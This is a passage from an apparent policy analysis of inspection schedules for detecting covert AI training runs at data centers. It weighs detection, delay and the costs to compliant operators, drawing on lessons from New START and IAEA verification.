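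The 26% figure should not be applied to data centers. A passenger can buy a ticket in seconds and has then complied for the whole trip, while an evader may need a day to clear its site and then pauses for only a few days before resuming. A visible warning probably still turns some catches into temporary compliance. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the value of the temporary compliance, which for a covert run is a few days of delay.

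Inspectors also can't walk into a secure data center unrecognized, and cameras may be the closest equivalent. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check when they visit. Data centers already have security cameras, so these would intrude less than a permanent team, and the evader would have to hide from them every day.

### Spreading visits or concentrating them

Suppose the inspectorate has twelve one-day visits for twelve data centers, one of which hides a covert run. If inspectors visit each site once, they have a 10% chance of finding the run, and the evader loses four days. If they instead make all twelve visits to one randomly chosen site, they have a one-in-twelve chance of picking the right one. When they do, they have a 72% chance of finding the run, and the evader loses 48 days. The overall chance of finding the run therefore falls to 72% / 12 = 6%,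 while the evader's expected loss stays at 48 / 12 = four days.

This changes if inspectors suspect a particular site. If q is the probability that the run is there, concentrating visits on that site gives a better chance of a catch when q × 72% is greater than 10%, which requires q to be above about 14%. It delays the evader more on average when q × 48 is greater than four, which requires only about 8%. When q is between 8% and 14%, inspectors should spread their visits if they want a catch and concentrate them if they want delay. These figures again assume that pausing doesn't make the run harder to find.

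The United States concentrated inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory about as heavily as inspectors can be concentrated at one site. Gottemoeller (2020), in *The New START Verification Regime*, calls this monitoring expensive and says it wouldn't have caught Russia's later violation of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because the forbidden missile came from somewhere else. The United States found that violation by monitoring flight tests. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, which ended the monitoring at Votkinsk, so she had a reason to play down its value.

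New START didn't allow a second inspection of the same base in the same year. That would be a bad rule for data centers, because an evader visited in February could train without interruption until the new year. Inspectors should keep a site in the lottery after they have visited it.

### What visits cost compliant sites

Most data centers that inspectors visit will probably be compliant, and their operators lose working time, staff time and some control over their secrets.

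According to Gottemoeller, nuclear bases essentially have to shut down while foreign inspectors are present. The shutdown can last for days, because staff prepare the site beforehand and assess the visit afterward. Under START, the predecessor to New START, one visit could follow right after another, which was especially hard on submarines with strict departure schedules. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* quotes Gottemoeller as having heard "loud and clear" from the American military about these "operational interruptions".

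The negotiators responded by making visits fewer and longer. START had allowed 28 inspections a year of 12 different types. New START combined them into two types and allowed 18 a year. The number of visits allowed per site still rose, from 0.40 to 0.51 a year, because Russia had fewer sites by then. Gottemoeller, in *New START*, gives 70 inspectable facilities for the Soviet Union when START began and 35 for Russia under the new treaty. Myers expected the combined visits to be more demanding for the people at each base.

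Smith (2020) criticizes this bargain in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, arguing that the Obama administration gave up strong verification for minor savings and the military's convenience. This criticism is mostly about other measures, though, such as the rules for counting warheads. New START expired on February 5, 2026 (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026).

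For a commercial data center, the main cost of inspections is probably lost service. At the rate used earlier, a compliant operator that stops all 10,000 of its chips loses almost $1 million in profit a day, or about $12 million over twelve inspection days a year. If twenty employees spend each of those days with the inspectors, at $2,000 per person per day, their time adds only $480,000.

Longer visits also give inspectors more opportunity to learn things they shouldn't. New START dealt with this by letting inspectors choose one missile at random and count its covered warheads. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly suggests that inspectors visit only the largest AI clusters and check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. They wouldn't need to see the operator's models or data.

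Compliant operators may also need some warning for practical reasons. During negotiations in the 1990s to strengthen the IAEA's powers, several countries asked for at least, for example, two hours' notice. The officials accompanying inspectors might not have access to every building on a site, and arranging it took time, according to a history of the talks by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, quoted in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Some countries also worried about cost, mainly developing countries that feared losing technical assistance.

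The countries that accepted the stronger rules agreed to two hours' notice for some inspections, down from 24. Two hours would give a data center time to find its escorts and keys, but would not give an evader the day it needs in the example. An evader could still replace the covert training run with another job in that time, so the rule works only if inspectors can detect the run from the traces that remain.

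### The burden ratio

A simple way to compare schedules is to divide the evader's loss by that of a compliant site:

burden ratio = training days an evader loses / working days a compliant site loses

If a compliant site stops work only while inspectors are there, it loses 12 days under either schedule in the 12-day example. The ratio is 48 / 12 = 4 for short visits and 18 / 12 = 1.5 for long ones. If the site also needs a day to prepare for each visit and a day to recover, as a missile base might, it loses 36 days to the short visits and 16 to the long ones. The ratios fall to 1.3 and 1.1, and most of the short visits' advantage disappears.

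More frequent visits don't raise the ratio by themselves. Twice as many one-day visits cost the evader 96 days and a compliant site 24, which is still a ratio of 4. They can even lower it, because an evader that has to pause often may find it cheaper to hide all the time. Suppose it could do so by giving up 10% of its compute, or 36.5 days a year, and would accept the extra risk of having the run on site during visits:

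| One-day visits a year | Evader's best response | Evader loses | Compliant site loses | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | pauses | 24 days | 6 days | 4 |
| 12 | hides all the time | 36.5 days | 12 days | 3 |
| 24 | hides all the time | 36.5 days | 24 days | 1.5 |

Once the evader has switched, extra visits do not reduce its training time any further, but compliant sites lose another day for each one. Extra visits might still be worthwhile for detection, because the run is now always there to find.

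Inspectors can improve the ratio further by stopping less of the site. In a rough calculation, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes that examining one AI chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips and an evader has tampered with 10,000 of them. Checking 22 chips at random gives about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9^22) of picking at least one tampered chip. At a compliant site of the same size, the check stops 2,200 chips for a day, which is equivalent to stopping the whole site for about 32 minutes. The evader doesn't know which chips inspectors will pick, so it has to prepare all 10,000. If that still takes four days, the ratio is above 180. But this works only if examining a chip reveals the tampering, which again depends on suitable hardware.

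For comparison, the same calculation assumes that a nuclear facility loses two days of production a year to inspections. Twelve full-day stops would be six times that.

The burden ratio also leaves out the number of compliant sites. If inspectors visit 100 compliant sites for every evader, and each site stops work for a full day twelve times, the compliant sites lose 1,200 working days in total, or 25 for every day of training the evader loses. Delaying the evader could hardly justify that burden by itself.

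### When delay should affect the choice

There are good reasons to put detection ahead of delay. Finding a covert run can end it, provided that governments act, while slowing it only makes it finish later. Inspectors can also measure how likely they are to find a run by staging hidden ones and looking for them, but they can't observe how much time an uncaught evader has lost.

Detection may depend more on continuous monitoring than on visits. After studying 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuously tracking things like power use and chip exports as the main safeguard. Inspectors would visit when something looked wrong or a government asked, and would make routine visits only to the most important sites. Scher and colleagues, whose draft relies on continuous verification, point out that American meat producers already can't slaughter animals unless government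 inspectors are present.

An inspectorate should give delay some weight when two schedules are about equally likely to catch the evader. It could set a minimum chance of detection and a maximum burden on compliant sites, then choose the remaining schedule that delays an evader the most. With a minimum of 70% and a maximum of 12 days, both schedules in the first example qualify if pausing hides nothing, and the inspectorate would choose the twelve short visits because they delay the evader by 30 more days. If pausing cuts the chances of detection to 11% and 51%, neither schedule qualifies, and the inspectorate should work on shorter notice and better records before it considers delay.
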